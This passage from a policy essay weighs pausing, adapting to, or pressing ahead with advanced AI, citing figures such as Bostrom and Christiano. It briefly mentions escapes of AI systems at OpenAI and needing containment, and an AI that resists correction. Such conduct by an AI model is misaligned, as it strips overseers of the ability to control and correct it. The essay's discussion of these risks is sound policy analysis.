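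The need for secrecy creates a similar conflict. Patel reports that Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Christiano fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and that the companies would then have to keep racing however badly their own models were behaving. But supporters of adaptation recommend giving thousands of hospitals and power companies early access to the best models, and an account could be stolen from any of them. AI companies could reduce this danger by running the models on their own computers, so that hospitals and power companies could use them without receiving the weights or learning how the models were trained.

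A pause could also leave people less prepared for advanced AI. Bostrom notes that if AI stops improving in public while hardware and algorithms continue to advance, much stronger systems will arrive before people have learned to live with weaker ones. This is a strong objection to withholding AI that is already reasonably safe, but it matters less for a limit such as MIRI's, which would leave existing systems in use.

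### The case for each approach

**Restraint first** makes most sense if the first serious failure could cause human extinction. People learned to make aircraft safe by investigating crashes, but no one would be left to learn from an extinction. Supporters add that developers keep being surprised by what they build. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post about the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability comparable to a state's in its Mythos model, and they also cite the escapes at OpenAI. If developers cannot predict what the next model will do, no one can prepare a defence against it. This argument is hard to answer for a system that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed. It is less persuasive for weaker systems, and its supporters still need a limit that would hold.

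The argument for **adaptation first** starts with how easily restrictions on AI could fail. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions rely on a single point of control, which one discovery that makes models cheap to train could remove. A society that had relied on restrictions would then face all the danger at once, with no other protection. Resilience is spread across thousands of institutions, so one failure matters less. Adaptation is probably the best approach to misuse, and to passive loss of control if institutions act early, but it offers much less protection against an AI that resists correction.

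Many people want both adaptation and restraint, in sequence. Bostrom's version, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to quickly reach the ability to build superintelligence, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best pause is between a few months and a few years. The launch should come earlier if tests go well and later if they do not.

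A more gradual version slows development before that point. The researcher Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket to a car already going 65 miles an hour. On this view, AI could still advance quickly by historical standards, and institutions would have time to respond.

The sequence uses restraint when it is likely to be most valuable, but it depends on people recognising the right moment and being able to stop. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he says the current lead is only a few months, which may be shorter than the pause his model calls for. The system would be most dangerous while researchers were studying it, so they would need better containment than OpenAI had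 in July.

The argument for **proceeding without delay** is that people are dying now whom superintelligence might save. By Bostrom's figure, 170,000 people die every day, or about 310 million in five years, which is nearly 4% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a five-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly four percentage points to save as many existing lives as it lost. In reality, new treatments would need trials and factories, and some deaths have nothing to do with disease, so a delay would lose fewer lives than this. But the number is unlikely to be zero, and people who call for delay should say how many deaths they would accept.

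wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, adds that a short pause might turn into a very long one. AI now advances quickly because investors expect it to, and if they lost confidence, the money might not come back. Suppose a five-year pause had a one-in-five chance of lasting 50 years instead. Its expected length would be 14 years, and it would have to cut the risk by 1.4 points instead of 0.5 to be worth it in the 1,000-year example.

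That is a real drawback, but many of the autumn estimates are high enough that a moderately effective delay would still be worthwhile. The argument is decisive only if a pause would probably become permanent, and there are precedents for both outcomes. The halt to recombinant DNA experiments ended within a year and a large industry followed, while the bans on human cloning are still in force.
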